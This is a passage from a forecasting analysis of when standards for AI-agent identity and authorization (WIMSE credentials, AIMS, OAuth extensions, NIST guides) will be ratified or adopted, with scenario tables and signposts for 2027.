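The forecast for OAuth reaching a majority assumes growth of 0.6 percentage points a month, halfway between DMARC's pace before and after the Google and Yahoo rule. If the measured 30% share is treated as a mid-2026 figure, OAuth needs another 20 points, which would take 33 months at that pace. This is the least reliable of the six medians because the starting figure comes from a single scan.

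The six probabilities add up to 1.33, so a forecaster should expect one or two of the questions to resolve yes. Probabilities, unlike medians, can be added this way even when the outcomes are correlated. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that all six resolve no would be 21%. The true chance is probably higher, because a shortage of reviewers would make a yes less likely on four of the questions at once.

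### Where published expectations differ

WIMSE's charter set 31 March 2025 as the date for submitting the token work to the IESG, two years before the April 2027 submission of the credentials draft in the typical case above. The gap is mainly due to the age of the charter date, which reflects what people hoped before they had a group draft. The IETF history of the group shows that the date was set when the charter was approved in March 2024 and had not been changed by late June 2026.

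The group's more recent plans have been optimistic too. The *WIMSE Working Group Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that in July 2025 the group aimed to have several documents in last call before its November meeting in Montreal. The credentials draft reached last call only in mid-2026 and then missed its November target. These delays are a reason to treat the group's next target as the early end of a range.

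The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, infers from DAWN's schedule that there will be no protocol specification for agent discovery before December 2027. That matches the draft charter's target and is reasonable if "specification" means a finished text. Companies could build on a working draft well before then. DAWN's protocol covers only discovery, so it would not resolve any of the six questions.

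*Identity Before Capability*, an analysis by the foresight company Shaping Tomorrow, makes a bolder forecast. It predicts that NIST guides and IETF specifications will mature in 2026 and 2027, and that companies will require proof of agent identity from their suppliers in 2027 and 2028. From 2028 to 2030, this identity and authorization layer would determine which agents can deal with which organisations.

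Part of the disagreement is about what counts as settled. By 2028 a large company could easily require its suppliers to register their agents in Microsoft's or Okta's directory without an RFC. The forecasts above are about ratified documents, and the delegation forecast concerns organisations that don't share a login provider.

Other parts of the analysis look wrong. Shaping Tomorrow relies on European rules under the AI Act to force companies to converge, but the Commission's request for standards doesn't cover agent identity. The analysis also lists early signs that its forecast is on track. One is a draft NCCoE practice guide by the end of 2026, but by mid-November the centre hadn't published even a draft project description. Another is a commitment by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to support OAuth or WIMSE credentials in production. That sign is much further along, since OpenAI and Anthropic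 already accept workload credentials from customers' software.

### Three changes that would move the dates

The table shows the chance of meeting the deadline and the median date under three changes, each assumed to happen early in 2027. The shifts are judgement calls, except for the platform mandate calculation, which uses DMARC's measured growth.

| Question | Now | Severe incident | Platform requires OAuth | Rival specifications split the field |
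|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload credentials | 37%, March 2028 | No change | No change | No change |
| AIMS | 30%, late 2029 | No change | No change | No change |
| OAuth extension | 10%, early 2033 | 13%, mid-2032 | No change | 4%, 2034 |
| Communication protocol | 16%, late 2033 | 12%, mid-2034 | No change | 8%, late 2034 |
| NIST guide | 15%, mid-2031 | 20%, early 2031 | No change | 12%, late 2031 |
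| OAuth majority | 25%, spring 2029 | 35%, mid-2028 | 50%, late 2027 | No change |

A severe incident would probably speed up adoption more than ratification. WIMSE was already working on credentials that resist the kind of theft seen in the Drift attack of August 2025, and the attack did not noticeably speed up the group. An incident could even slow work on the communication protocol by strengthening the case for long security analysis. But if agents from several companies together caused a large loss, which has not happened yet, the OAuth group would have a better reason to choose a delegation draft quickly.

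Suppose a company with a popular agent announced that, from January 2027, its agent would refuse to connect to remote MCP servers without OAuth. At 0.6 points a month, OAuth's share would be about 34% by then. DMARC grew about two and a half times as fast after the Google and Yahoo rule, and at the same multiple OAuth would gain 1.5 points a month and reach 50% in late November 2027. If the rule took effect in April instead, OAuth would reach 50% in mid-January 2028, too late for the deadline. The company would also have to apply the rule to small and experimental servers, which are the most likely to be open.

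A rule like this would not speed up the RFCs, because OAuth is already finished. A large cloud company could instead require the WIMSE credentials by name. If that saved three months, the chance of publication by the end of 2027 would rise from 37% to about 50%. But everyone might then build to the current draft and lose interest in the RFC.

Standards are most likely to split over delegation. The IETF (2026) minutes of a June meeting describe a search with Anthropic's Claude that found 32 drafts on agents and delegation submitted in six months, including seven on how delegation should work. A slow choice between them would cause the harm. Shaping Tomorrow estimates that fragmentation would cause a delay of 12 to 18 months but gives no calculation. A 12-month delay would leave an OAuth extension adopted in mid-2027 with only nine months to spare after security analysis, so its chance falls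 to 4%.

There are also reasons to think a split would be limited. All 32 drafts cite existing standards and working group documents, so they mostly share a base. In Flanagan's example of groups dividing the work, Web Bot Auth handles crawler authentication, which the AI Preferences group leaves out. Competition over delegation would therefore do little harm to the credentials that delegation relies on.

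### Signs to watch in 2027

Today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that would follow each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The chance that WIMSE submits the credentials draft by the end of April is about 55%. If it does, the forecast should rise from 37% to 60%, and if it doesn't, the forecast should fall to 9%. The weighted average is 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 9% = 37%. A forecaster who would move to 60% if the draft were submitted but stay at 37% if it weren't should already be above 37%.

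The IETF normally meets in March, July and November. The table gives the updated probability that the answer to each question is yes. These probabilities are judgements based on the calculations above.

| When | Sign | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | The IETF database names a shepherd for the credentials draft | Credentials: 42% | Credentials: 33% |
| March meeting | The IESG has approved WIMSE's practices document | Credentials: 40% | Credentials: 33% |
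| 30 March | The new MCP version requires authorization on remote servers | OAuth majority: 35% | OAuth majority: 24% |
| End of March | NIST publishes a draft project description for agent identity | NIST guide: 20% | NIST guide: 11% |
| End of April | WIMSE submits the credentials draft to the IESG | Credentials: 60% | Credentials: 9% |
| End of June | A new scan of at least 1,000 MCP servers finds OAuth on 40% or more | OAuth majority: 45% | If the scan finds 33% or less: 10% |
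| July meeting | AIMS has entered working group last call | AIMS: 50% | AIMS: 21% |
| July meeting | The OAuth group has adopted a draft on agents from other organisations | OAuth extension: 20% | OAuth extension: 3% |
| July meeting | The IESG has chartered a group for agent communication | Communication protocol: 21% | Communication protocol: 3% |
| 28 September | The new MCP version includes rules for delegation between companies | OAuth extension: no change, but use could start about a year sooner | No change |
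| End of December | NIST publishes a draft practice guide | NIST guide: 50% | NIST guide: 9% |

These changes should not be added together when two signs concern the same document. For example, appointing a shepherd is a step towards submission, so once WIMSE submits the credentials draft, the forecast is 60% whether or not the shepherd was appointed early.

Two dates give a quick check on the credentials draft. The current version expires on 3 May 2027, and if it has been neither revised nor submitted by then, the chance of an RFC that year is below 3%. A draft submitted after the end of July would almost certainly be too late for an RFC in 2027, however good the text, because even quick review and editing take five months in total.
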